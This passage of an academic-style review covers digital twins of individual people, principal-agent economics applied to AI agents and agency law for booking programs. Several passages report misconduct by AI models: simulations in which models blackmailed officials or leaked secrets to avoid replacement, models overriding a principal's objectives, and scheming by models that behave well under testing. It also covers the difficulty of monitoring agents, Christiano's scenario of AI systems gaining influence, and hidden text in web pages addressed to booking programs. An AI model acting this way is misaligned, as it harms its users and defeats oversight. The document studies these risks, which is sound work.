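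Several later papers are also dissatisfied with preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick" models of value, which would capture more of the content of people's values than a ranking does. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adopts the label "preferentist" and adds that developers who fine-tune language models treat preferences as though they were the same for everyone and never changed. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) disagrees about the remedy. It argues that even coherent preferences often harm society, and that people with bad values may agree on bad standards. This objection to acting on some preferences would remain even if a program could infer all of them perfectly.

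*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the idea of constructed preferences furthest. If people form preferences partly through dealing with an AI system, the system can satisfy them by changing what people want. Suppose the booking program has listed evening flights first for a year, and the traveller now always picks one. The provider can't tell from her choices whether the program learned her taste or created it. It could show some travellers the flights in random order to see how much the order affects what they pick. But it would still have to decide whether her taste before she used the program should count for more than her taste now.

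## Simulating particular people

The traveller could also tell her program about herself. If she talked for two hours about her work, her family and the trips she had hated, the program could put the transcript into a language model's prompt and ask the model to answer as she would. Nobody would have to write formulas for her attitudes or fit a utility function to her bookings. The model would also add assumptions about what people usually want, which it learned from human writing and couldn't get from her choices alone. Researchers call this kind of simulation a digital twin when it represents one particular person.

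### A thousand interviews

For *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (2024), first released as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about topics ranging from their childhood to their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes), took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

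To simulate a participant, Park and colleagues put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The best-known result is that the simulations were about 85 per cent accurate on the survey. That figure is relative to how well people reproduce their own answers. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later, and her simulation matches 68 of her answers. Its score is

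68 / 80 = 0.85

so the simulation is wrong about 32 of her answers, not 15. The division is reasonable, since nobody should expect a simulation to predict answers that she would change herself. But a score of 1 is not a ceiling. If she says yes to some question 80 per cent of the time, at random, two of her own answers will agree only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A simulation that always says yes agrees with her 80 per cent of the time, and scores 1.18.

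In a later version, Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, and the score fell to 0.83 (65.67 per cent divided by 79.53). A model given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.74, so most of the headline figure doesn't depend on the interview.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited back people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances and reasoning, this time for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a certain article. The language model GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and had to predict the new ones.

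They measured accuracy as one minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers tended to give high answers too.

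| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 scored by a model that knows nothing about the person, and random answers score 0.629. The correlation of about 0.20 is similar to the one between height and intelligence.

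Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated them across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Nearly everyone rates a beach holiday above filing a tax return, for example, so a single set of answers used for everybody would correlate well with most people's answers across questions. It would not distinguish people who like beaches more from those who like them less.

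### Right on average, wrong about each person

Suppose four travellers rate dawn flights from 1 to 7:

| | Ana | Bruno | Carla | Dario | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Twin | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The twins have the right average and spread because they give the same four ratings as the real people, in a different order. The correlation between the twins' ratings and the real people's is zero. An airline could use these twins to decide how many dawn flights to run, but a program could not use them to book a flight for Ana.

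Correlation can also improve without a gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins built only from demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins built from more information might predict 3 and 5. Both pairs of predictions are off by one point per person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. This is how 500 answers could improve the correlation in the mega-study while hardly affecting accuracy.

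Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked whether researchers could replace some of their participants with digital twins. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and added one on what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, where knowing a person's party ought to help. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer data improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of human participants a study needed.

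The twins in the mega-study also differed less from one another than the people they simulated did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about that person than to the person's own. The twins' average answers differed significantly from the human averages for 105 outcomes.

### Better twins, up to a point

Some later results are more favourable. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. Their best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, and their best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the figure in the mega-study. I suspect much of the difference arises because the held-back questions came from the same survey as the rest. A person's answers about her job and household constrain one another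 more than they constrain her reaction to a new experiment.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated their simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given only demographic facts, the model matched a generic simulation, one of nobody in particular, 75 per cent of the time and the real person 61 per cent of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, it matched the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and the person 73 per cent, while people matched their own earlier answers 80 per cent of the time. At least on these questions, the twins were then more like the individual than like the generic simulation. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality scores, reports less encouraging results. In many of its set-ups, the models' predictions stayed close to those they would make for people in general, and low average error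 did not show that they had captured the individual.

Even the improved simulations failed in games involving money, which included dividing a sum with a stranger and deciding whether to trust one. No simulation built from a prompt predicted people's choices more closely than a guess of the group average would have. The simulations leaned too far towards the choice that earned the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect what they do under different incentives. That is a serious limitation for simulating desires, since most theories connect desire to action.

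Park and colleagues estimate that an interview transcript states the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentions that she is a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. That inference is sound, but it depends on a fact about her situation and doesn't require the model to represent anything she wants.

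### Centaur

Researchers can train a model on what people do, rather than describe a person to a general-purpose model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. The transcripts contained the instructions, what the participant saw and which key she pressed, and the researchers trained the model to predict only the key presses.

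Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data had not been used to train it. It predicted each choice from the instructions and that person's earlier choices, and beat specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments that compared them. The margin was moderate when the logarithmic scores are converted to probabilities. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 for the specialised models and 56 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also predicted choices well when the story in a task from its training changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and it did better than Llama on logical reasoning, which the extra training had not covered.

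Centaur learned about each participant only from her choices during the session, since the data included nothing about her age or personality. In a larger follow-up, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used data from 208,021 participants to test whether adding such facts to the prompt would help. Including age, nationality, education, questionnaire results and similar details made almost no difference to predictions about individuals across the models they tested. Most digital twins run on models trained to be useful assistants. The researchers also found that this training makes a text predictor a worse model of human behaviour, and that the effect has grown in newer models.

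### Predicting a choice without the reasons for it

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Critics replied that a model can predict people's choices without making choices the way people do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines, one paying out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20. After 50 rounds, the payout rates swap. People notice after a few losses and change machines. A model that predicts "same as last time" will be right in most rounds, because people rarely switch, but if it plays the game itself, it stays with the wrong machine after the swap.

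When Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted choices less well but adapted more. The comparison choices came from a simple learning model rather than from people, which weakens the test. But Centaur also departed from human data in another slot-machine game, one from its training. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like play in that game, but they looked at total winnings and the overall amount of exploring, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed as the game went on.

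Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur by removing information that a participant would need. In one task, people learn which trees grow well in which garden. Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks they tested. In two of the four, it did so even when they deleted everything except the letters that the person had pressed. Those predictions can't depend on what the person believed about the trees, because the input didn't mention trees. Centaur did predict better with the full text, so the task information had some effect on its predictions.

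*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, and that a model like it could probably fit any data with regular patterns, human or not. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human minds, so it behaves implausibly when experimenters give it absurd instructions.

These are good objections to treating Centaur as a theory, but a predictor can help researchers find one. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule did not, and in those cases people had sided with a better expert against the majority. An easily understood rule that combined both considerations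 then fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

### Attitudes, answers or a type of person

To represent the traveller's attitudes, a simulation has to give the right results when her circumstances change, but it doesn't have to think as she does. It can match many of her survey answers without meeting this requirement, because it might have learned only her earlier answers and similar ones, or only what is typical of people like her. Kinzinger and Hartmann require only that a twin behave as a similar person could have, which is close to requiring typical behaviour and is enough for most market research.

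Suppose Ines and Marta have the same age, job and income, and both told an interviewer that they prefer evening flights to dawn ones. Ines also complained about early mornings, while Marta said she hates to miss a day at the office. Now their office closes for the day of the trip, and the dawn flight is 60 euros cheaper.

| What the simulations have captured | Ines | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers | Evening | Evening |
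| What is typical of such people | The same flight for both | The same flight for both |
| Attitudes | Evening | Dawn |

To run this as an experiment, researchers would interview several hundred people and have each book two real trips in random order, one on a working day and one when the office is closed. They would record the simulations' predictions beforehand, then repeat every prediction using the interview of someone else with the same age, job and income. If the borrowed interviews worked just as well, the simulations had captured only a type of person. If people's own interviews predicted the ordinary trip better, but not who would switch flights when the office closed, the simulations had captured people's answers. They would have captured something of people's reasons only if people's own interviews also improved the predictions of who would switch. People who construct their preferences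 on the spot would make the result less clear, so the researchers should repeat some of the choices to see how stable they are.

The five experiments that Park and colleagues included come close to this, because they randomly varied the situation that participants faced. But each participant saw only one version of each experiment, so the experiments compared groups, and even the best simulations typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold. In the most direct evidence so far, from Wang, Hunt and colleagues, the twins barely predicted which individuals respond more strongly than others.

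## Applying the economics of delegation to machines

A program could represent the traveller's wishes perfectly and still not serve them. A human travel agent may know which flight she would like and sell her a different one because it pays him a higher commission. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1970s, mostly in companies that shareholders own and managers run. Their agency theory describes a principal who delegates work to an agent whose interests differ from hers and who knows things she doesn't. A booking program also works for somebody and has information that person lacks, but it may have no interests of its own.

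### Differing interests and unequal information

In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling used the term agency costs for what owners lose by letting someone else run their company. *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025) explains that these costs have three parts. The principal, in this case the owner, spends money on monitoring the agent, who runs the company. The agent spends money on bonding, which means providing guarantees of good conduct, such as a warranty. Some loss remains because the agent still doesn't do exactly what the principal would want.

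Before hiring, a principal can't tell how able or reliable the candidates are, a problem economists call hidden information. It leads to adverse selection, in which an offer that suits the average candidate attracts too many bad ones. The principal can ask for references, set a trial task or look for qualifications that are hard to fake. She can also design an offer that makes candidates sort themselves. For example, a low wage during an apprenticeship, with a rise at the end, puts off people who don't expect to finish.

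Once a principal has hired an agent, she may not be able to see how hard he works or what risks he takes. Economists call this hidden action, and they call the temptation it creates moral hazard. In 1979 Bengt Holmström worked out which contracts are best for a principal in this position, and they are always compromises. If she ties pay closely to results, the agent has a strong reason to work, but he also bears the risk of events he can't control, such as an airline strike, and wants compensation for it.

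According to Kathleen Eisenhardt's 1989 review, agency theory assumes that people are mostly self-interested, can't foresee everything and differ in how much risk they accept, and that a principal can buy information. A principal should therefore pay for behaviour (a salary, with rules and supervision) when she can easily observe it, and for results (a commission or a bonus) when those are easier to measure.

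### A contract with a travel agent

Suppose the traveller hires a human travel agent, Felix, to find her a seat to Vienna on a busy Friday. A quick search has a 0.4 chance of success. If he spends the evening ringing airlines, the chance is 0.8, but he would want 10 euros for the lost evening. She can see whether he finds a seat, but not how hard he tried. She offers him a bonus of *b* euros if he succeeds and nothing if he fails, and she can't fine him.

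1. If he works hard, he expects to gain 0.8*b* − 10.
2. If he makes a quick search, he expects to gain 0.4*b*.
3. He works hard if 0.8*b* − 10 is at least 0.4*b*, so *b* must be at least 25.

With a bonus of 25, she expects to pay 0.8 × 25, or 20 euros. The evening costs him 10, so he expects to gain 10, a surplus economists call an agency rent. If she could watch him work, she could pay him 10 and he would have no surplus.

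The rent can prevent worthwhile work. Suppose the seat is worth 40 euros to her. Hard work raises its expected value from 16 to 32, a gain of 16, and costs Felix only 10 in effort. But she has to pay him 20 for it, which leaves her with 12. She does better by offering no bonus and accepting a quick search, which is worth 16 to her.

Monitoring reduces the rent. Suppose checking Felix's phone records would expose a lazy search one time in four, and she could then withhold the bonus. The bonus she needs to offer falls to 20, and her expected payment falls to 16. If she would want the hard work even without the check, the check is worth up to 4 euros to her. Fines would also reduce the rent. If she paid him 15 for success and charged him 10 for failure, the difference between the two outcomes would still be 25, but his expected pay would be 10. Felix might refuse such terms, though, or ask for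 more because he dislikes the risk.

### What the terms refer to in a program

Now replace Felix with the booking program. Most of the terms in the contract presuppose a desire or a belief, and some presuppose both.

| Term in the contract | What it presupposes about Felix | What it might refer to in the program |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of effort, 10 | Desire: he would rather do something else that evening | Computing time, which somebody else pays for, or a tendency to avoid long tasks |
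| The bonus, *b* | Desire: he wants money | Nothing, unless the program pursues money or something that money buys |
| The chances, 0.4 and 0.8 | Belief: he thinks that ringing airlines helps | An estimate inside the model, if it has a stable one |
| The promise to pay | Belief: he expects her to keep it | The text of the offer, which the model may treat as fiction |
| The comparison of 0.8*b* − 10 with 0.4*b* | Both: he does what he believes will get him more of what he wants | A disposition to search harder when the offer rises |
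| Taking the job | Both: he prefers it to the alternatives he knows of | Nothing, since the program runs when somebody starts it |

For an interpretationist, a disposition to search harder would be enough. If the program worked harder whenever the bonus passed a certain level, across many kinds of task, the contract would describe it as well as it describes Felix. A representationalist would also look for internal states that stand for the payment and guide the search. The stable preferences between tasks that Wang and colleagues found in language models give "the cost of effort" some meaning, but they don't provide the traveller with a way to pay the program.

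In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) conclude that agents built on language models don't meet all the theory's criteria for a normal agent. Their behaviour can change when someone paraphrases a request, and they can't consent to an arrangement that normally needs both sides' agreement. A principal who wants to change such an agent's incentives has to know what "motivates" it or assume that it responds to the same things as people. If rewording the offer changes the program's effort more than doubling the bonus does, the program has no threshold like Felix's 25.

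The contract does fit the company that runs the program. The company wants revenue, pays for computing time, and decides how thoroughly the program searches. If a thorough search costs it 10 euros and the traveller pays only for success, the company needs a bonus of at least 25 euros, as Felix did. We can apply the contract this way without settling whether the program wants anything. Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that private companies develop the most advanced agents for profit, and that an agent could use a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. An apparent conflict between the traveller and her program may therefore be a conflict between her and the company that provides it.

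### A bonus and a training reward

Developers also speak of rewarding a model, but by a reward they mean a score used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a formula or a judge scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model doesn't have to expect the score, receive it or want it.

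Let *q* be the probability that the booking program makes a thorough search, and suppose that training gives it a score of *r* for each success. Its average score is

*r* × (0.4 + 0.4*q*)

This rises with *q* as long as *r* is positive, so even a tiny reward favours thorough searches. There is no threshold of 25 because nothing in the formula corresponds to Felix's lost evening. If developers subtract 10 for each thorough search to save computing time, the average becomes *r* × (0.4 + 0.4*q*) − 10*q*, which again rises with *q* only if *r* is more than 25. But the developers chose the 10, and it doesn't measure what the program would rather be doing. The program also earns no rent, because nobody pays it.

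A bonus relies on what Felix already wants, so its effect may end when the traveller withdraws it. A training reward changes the program itself, and that change can last after the scoring stops. The scores may not show which goal the program has acquired, because a goal of finding seats and a goal of pleasing whoever is judging could earn the same scores, as Friedl and colleagues' honest model and evaluation simulator did.

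So advice to "give the agent the right incentives" can mean offering terms to a program that already exists or choosing how to train it. The traveller can't choose how to train it. Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson similarly argued in *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023) that most discussion of AI safety assumes one designer and one agent, whereas the people who use a pre-trained model usually didn't design it and have many different aims. Training the model to suit its designer doesn't remove its conflicts with everyone else.

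Bonuses and training rewards share the weakness of depending on something measurable. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described organisations that reward "A" while hoping for "B". If the traveller pays Felix a bonus based only on finding a seat, Felix may book one with a connection she can't make. A program trained on the same measure may learn to do so too.

### Contracts with gaps

The traveller could add a term about connections, but she could never list everything that matters to her. No contract covers everything, because the parties can't foresee every event and some terms aren't worth the effort of writing. In 2019 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared the reward that developers specify for an AI system to an incomplete contract. Developers also leave out things they care about, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell,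 whom Kolt quotes, warns that a system will often push whatever its objective omits to an extreme value. For example, a program scored only on price might send the traveller through four airports in two nights to save six euros.

Felix wouldn't do that, even if his contract mentioned only the price. He knows what travellers normally put up with, what the law requires and what would ruin his reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that human contracts work because law and culture supply terms that the parties left out. They proposed research on AI systems that can use these institutions to fill gaps in their instructions, as people do. If the traveller didn't mention visas, such a program still wouldn't route her through a country she can't enter.

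This comparison applies to machines much better than the bonus does. It requires only a difference between the objective somebody wrote down and the one she had in mind, and a program with no interests of its own can still exploit that difference. The gap-filling is harder to transfer. Language models have read a great deal about law and custom, so they may know what travellers put up with. But Felix also has a reason to act on that knowledge, because he cares about his customers, his reputation or his fee, whereas developers have to train a model to act on it.

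### Programs that delegate to programs

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) want to apply all of principal-agent theory to systems in which one program divides a job among others and combines their answers. A supervising model might assign one program to find flights, another to find hotels and a third to check visa rules.

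The supervisor has less information than its subordinates, partly because each subordinate reads material that the supervisor hasn't seen. The calculations behind a model's answer are also hard to interpret, and the model's explanation may omit or misdescribe them. The supervisor would have difficulty reading everything itself, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once and models tend to lose track of information in long inputs. Reading everything would also leave little reason to delegate.

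None of this is harmful if the subordinates share the supervisor's goal and report truthfully. Rauba and colleagues' argument therefore also depends on a conflict of goals. They cite simulations in which Anthropic's researchers gave models from several developers access to a company's information. In at least some cases, models from every developer blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. This is evidence that conflicts can arise, though the researchers designed the scenarios to produce them.

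Rauba and colleagues then sort scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with the principal's, into the theory's two categories. A program that is already secretly working against its principal is a case of hidden action. A program that behaves well in tests to gain trust, but plans to misbehave later, is a case of hidden information, like a used-car seller who knows the car's faults. The distinction is useful because closer monitoring can catch the first program, but the second requires a test that it can't pass just by behaving well while it thinks someone is watching.

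For further remedies, they turn to mechanism design, in which economists choose rules that will lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. A mechanism consists of a decision rule, which determines an outcome *x*, and a transfer rule, which pays or charges each participant an amount *m*. A participant's payoff is

*v* = *u*(*x*, θ) + *m*

where *u* is how much she values the outcome and θ is what she privately knows about herself. Suppose the harness of a booking program blocks every payment above 200 euros. That is a decision rule, and it works whatever the program wants. A transfer rule works only if *m* matters to the program, and Rauba and colleagues don't identify a payment that would. They propose research on reputation scores, tournaments and similar schemes, but each of these needs an agent that cares about its score or about winning. They also accept that the idea of a "contract"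 is ill-defined for language models, and tentatively suggest that a model enters one when its developer releases it to the public.

Their defence of the theory's assumption that agents are rational is weaker. They argue that language models fit this assumption better than people do because developers train the models to optimise objective functions. But, as Smith and colleagues warned, a trained model does not necessarily pursue the objective its developers trained it on.

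### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Kolt agrees that software agents create the problems that agency theory describes, but he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on them.

On incentives, he quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that robots "don't necessarily care about money". Developers might be able to make a program care about its own resources, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver has pointed out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Felix, for example, wants money, so the traveller can motivate him with a bonus, but an airline can also tempt him with a commission. If a program has no use for money, the traveller can't motivate it with a bonus, but she also doesn't have to worry about an airline swaying it with a commission.

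Kolt adds that agents often fail because they lack the competence for an unfamiliar task, and not because they lack motivation. The contract can represent this too. If hard work costs *c* and raises the chance of success from *p* to *p*′, the bonus has to be at least

*c* / (*p*′ − *p*)

If Felix is so bad at ringing airlines that an evening of calls raises the chance only from 0.4 to 0.45, the traveller has to offer a bonus of 200 euros. If the calls don't change the chance at all, no bonus is large enough.

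There is little evidence on whether language models respond to offers. Zhou and Ackerman's models responded to a plea to work hard, but not to the promise of an outcome they preferred. Phelps and Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the agent's objectives conflicted with its principal's. Both models overrode the principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adapted more to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its existing tendencies. The experiment shows the kind of conflict the theory describes, in models that are now very old, but it didn't test whether payment would resolve it.

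Researchers could base a more exact test on Felix's contract. His effort depends on the bonus multiplied by the difference that hard work makes to the chance of success, so a bonus of 25 with a difference of 0.4 should move him as much as a bonus of 50 with a difference of 0.2. Researchers could offer a software agent something it can use, such as time on a kind of task it tends to choose, and vary both numbers without changing the rest of the wording. The agent would be responding to the incentive if its effort followed the product of the two numbers, and to the prompt if its effort changed only when the offer sounded more urgent.

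Kolt argues that software agents may be difficult to monitor because they may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and may do tasks that are hard to evaluate, such as making business decisions. He quotes the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the oddity of relying on humans to monitor systems designed to outperform them. Other programs could do the monitoring, but they have the same weaknesses as the agents, and people might trust the combination too much.

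Despite these serious difficulties, software is easier to monitor than Felix in some ways. The harness can record every search and payment. An engineer can run the program on a thousand imaginary trips before giving it a credit card, or replay one booking with a single detail changed, which no employer can do with a person. But the records don't show why the program did what it did, and a model that can tell imaginary trips from real ones may behave differently on the real ones.

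On enforcement, Kolt observes that principals can deter misconduct by human agents because they can dismiss them, penalise them or damage their reputations. A program has no savings to lose and does not fear prison. If developers gave it a desire for freedom so that they could threaten to take that freedom away, they would also give it a reason to resist shutdown. Shutting it down may also be expensive if a business depends on it.

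Deterrence is only one purpose of dismissal, though. The traveller can cancel the program's access to her card, which stops the harm whether or not the program can be deterred. Penalties can also fall on the provider, which cares about losing money and customers.

### Do smarter agents take more?

If incentives don't work and monitoring gets harder, delegation might become more dangerous as agents become more capable. In 2019 Paul Christiano described a future in which machines get very good at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or fewer complaints, while people gradually lose the ability to influence society's direction. Some of the systems might also seek influence for themselves.

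In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) took this to be a prediction of enormous agency failures and objected that nothing he knew of in the large literature on agency supports it. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when more of an agent's actions are hidden, when results are noisier, when the agent is harder to replace and when agents can coordinate more easily, but they have not found that it gets harder when agents are smarter. Their models usually assume a perfectly rational agent, and the agent's rents are still modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and sees no reason she would be worse off with more capable ones. He thinks anyone who expects machines to be radically different has to make the case.

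Christiano replied that the models assume a perfectly rational principal as well. A principal who can't follow her agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks information, so a wider gap in ability should raise agency costs. He also changed the example so that the king next door gets much smarter advisers. The child then has to rely more and more on her own advisers to compete, and her influence shrinks. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that the models with less rational principals don't show huge additional rents. But such models are rare, so they can't support a strong conclusion either way.

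The history of child monarchs doesn't settle the question either. Advisers have deposed some of them, but they have also deposed adults, so we would need to know whether children lost their thrones more often.

The assumptions behind Felix's contract show why the usual models produce modest losses. The traveller knows everything Felix might do, and the worst he can do is search quickly. Suppose he can also sell a copy of her passport for 50 euros. The bonus of 25 was the best contract for an agent with two options, but it doesn't stop him from taking a third that she hasn't thought of. A more capable agent will probably find more such options. She can't use the theory to find out whether any of them would be disastrous, because economists write the list of options into the model before calculating anything. Hanson is therefore right that the literature doesn't predict a catastrophe, but most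 of it leaves out the situation in which one would occur.

Christiano also thought that his scenario was not very different from one in which machines save what they earn and end up controlling most capital. Machines could do this without an unusually large rent on any single task, since a rent of 10 euros on each of a billion bookings comes to 10 billion euros. Hanson considers this scenario an older and separate worry about relative wealth. Here they disagree about whether property rights would protect people who no longer do most of the work, which agency theory doesn't address.

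It also matters who collects the rent. As long as a company owns the booking program, the company keeps any surplus on a booking. The program could accumulate wealth only if it controlled money or computing power and used them for its own goals, so the dispute depends partly on whether it has goals of its own.

### Trouble with the theory among humans

Some of these objections apply to people too. In 2002 the management scholar John Hendry described the "honest incompetence" of human agents who mean well but do the job badly, and discussed how hard it is for principals to specify their objectives. Kolt, who contrasts human motivation with machine competence, cites Hendry as an exception. People also hire experts whose work they can't judge, often because they lack the expertise themselves. Many human agents also answer to several principals at once. A public agency may be accountable to a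 parliament, a ministry and the courts, much as a booking program has to follow instructions from its developer, its operator and the traveller.

The assumption of self-interest has also drawn criticism. Zhang and Papagiannidis report that people in experiments regularly turn down unfair offers at a cost to themselves, and that employees often cooperate and stay loyal when they have little to gain from it. Supporters of stewardship theory, which dates from the 1990s, hold that some managers identify with their organisation and want it to do well. Strong incentives can drive out this kind of motivation. Suppose Felix takes pride in his work, and that pride is worth 12 euros to him if he tries hard. He will spend the evening ringing airlines for nothing, because 12 is more than 10. If the traveller then offers him a bonus of 5, the favour feels like a poorly paid job, and the value of his pride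 falls to 4. Hard work is now worth 4 + 0.8 × 5 − 10, or −2, and a quick search is worth 0.4 × 5, or 2, so he chooses the quick search.

So software isn't the only kind of agent that doesn't work for money. When money fails to move Felix, though, the traveller can usually guess what else would, because she knows roughly what people care about. She doesn't have that knowledge about a program. But spending limits and constant checks may harm a program's work less than Felix's, because the program may have no pride to hurt.

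Developers who train a model to adopt its users' goals are trying to produce something like a steward. If they succeeded completely, the conflict of interest that agency theory addresses would disappear. The traveller can't tell from a few good bookings whether they have succeeded, since a self-interested agent would also behave well while she was deciding how much to trust it. This is another case of hidden information, and it gives her a reason to keep the spending limit even if her program is not self-interested.

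## Applying the law of agency to machines

Felix owes the traveller duties as her legal agent, so if he takes a secret commission from an airline, she can sue him for it. This remedy doesn't depend on her watching him or paying him well. In the United States, most of the rules about legal agents come from court decisions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises these rules, and courts widely treat it as authoritative.

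### What makes someone a legal agent

Under the Restatement, an agency relationship arises when a principal shows that she agrees to have somebody act on her behalf and under her control, and he agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that he has to put her interests before his own. Only some of its elements are mental states:

| Element | What it requires | Is it a mental state? |
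|---|---|---|
| The principal's assent | Words or conduct showing that she wants Felix to act for her | Partly, since the law goes by what she showed |
| The agent's consent | Felix shows that he agrees, or otherwise consents | Yes, though his conduct may be the only evidence |
| Control | She can instruct him, assess his work and end the relationship | No, it is a power |
| Actual authority | Felix reasonably believes that she wants him to take the action | Yes, a belief about a desire |

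Actual authority determines what Felix may do in her name, although it isn't part of the definition. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an employer who tells her assistant one afternoon to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. He probably had the authority to do this, because the job was urgent and she hadn't mentioned price. In a variant in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the employer has set a limit of $100, and the assistant may have to pay the other $50 himself.

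The assistant has authority to use the expensive courier only if he believes that his employer wants it and that belief is reasonable. A court could apply the reasonableness requirement to a booking program without deciding whether the program believes anything. It could ask whether a reasonable person with the same instructions would have bought the same ticket. Consent is harder to replace with an outward standard. Desai and Riedl think software can't consent to a relationship with anyone, because people build it and switch it on.

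### Legal capacity and minds

A principal or an agent must also be a person in the legal sense, so a program does not qualify, whatever its mental capacities. The Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

Legal personality doesn't require a mind. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that the law has granted it to Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Since a river can be a legal person without having beliefs, a legislature could make the booking program one without changing its code. Proving that the program had beliefs and desires would not change its legal status.

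An article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, argued that treating sophisticated programs as legal agents would mainly protect the people who use them and deal with them. But separate status can also protect the company behind a program. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, it suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024. A California statute in force since January 2026 similarly prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't specify whose knowledge or intention counts.

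### One booking, several masters

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (2026), Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that the law of agency would fit these programs badly even if nobody objected to their legal status. Agency law assumes a pair, one principal and one agent. Suppose the traveller asks for a seat to Vienna for less than 500 euros. At least five parties influence what happens next:

1. The company that trained the model has made it responsive to instructions in whatever text it receives.
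2. The company that hosts the model filters requests, and may give customers on cheap plans less computing time.
3. The developer of the booking service has written a standing instruction, which the traveller can't see, to favour a partner airline.
4. The traveller types her request.
5. An airline's website returns a list of fares, which could contain hidden text addressed to booking programs.

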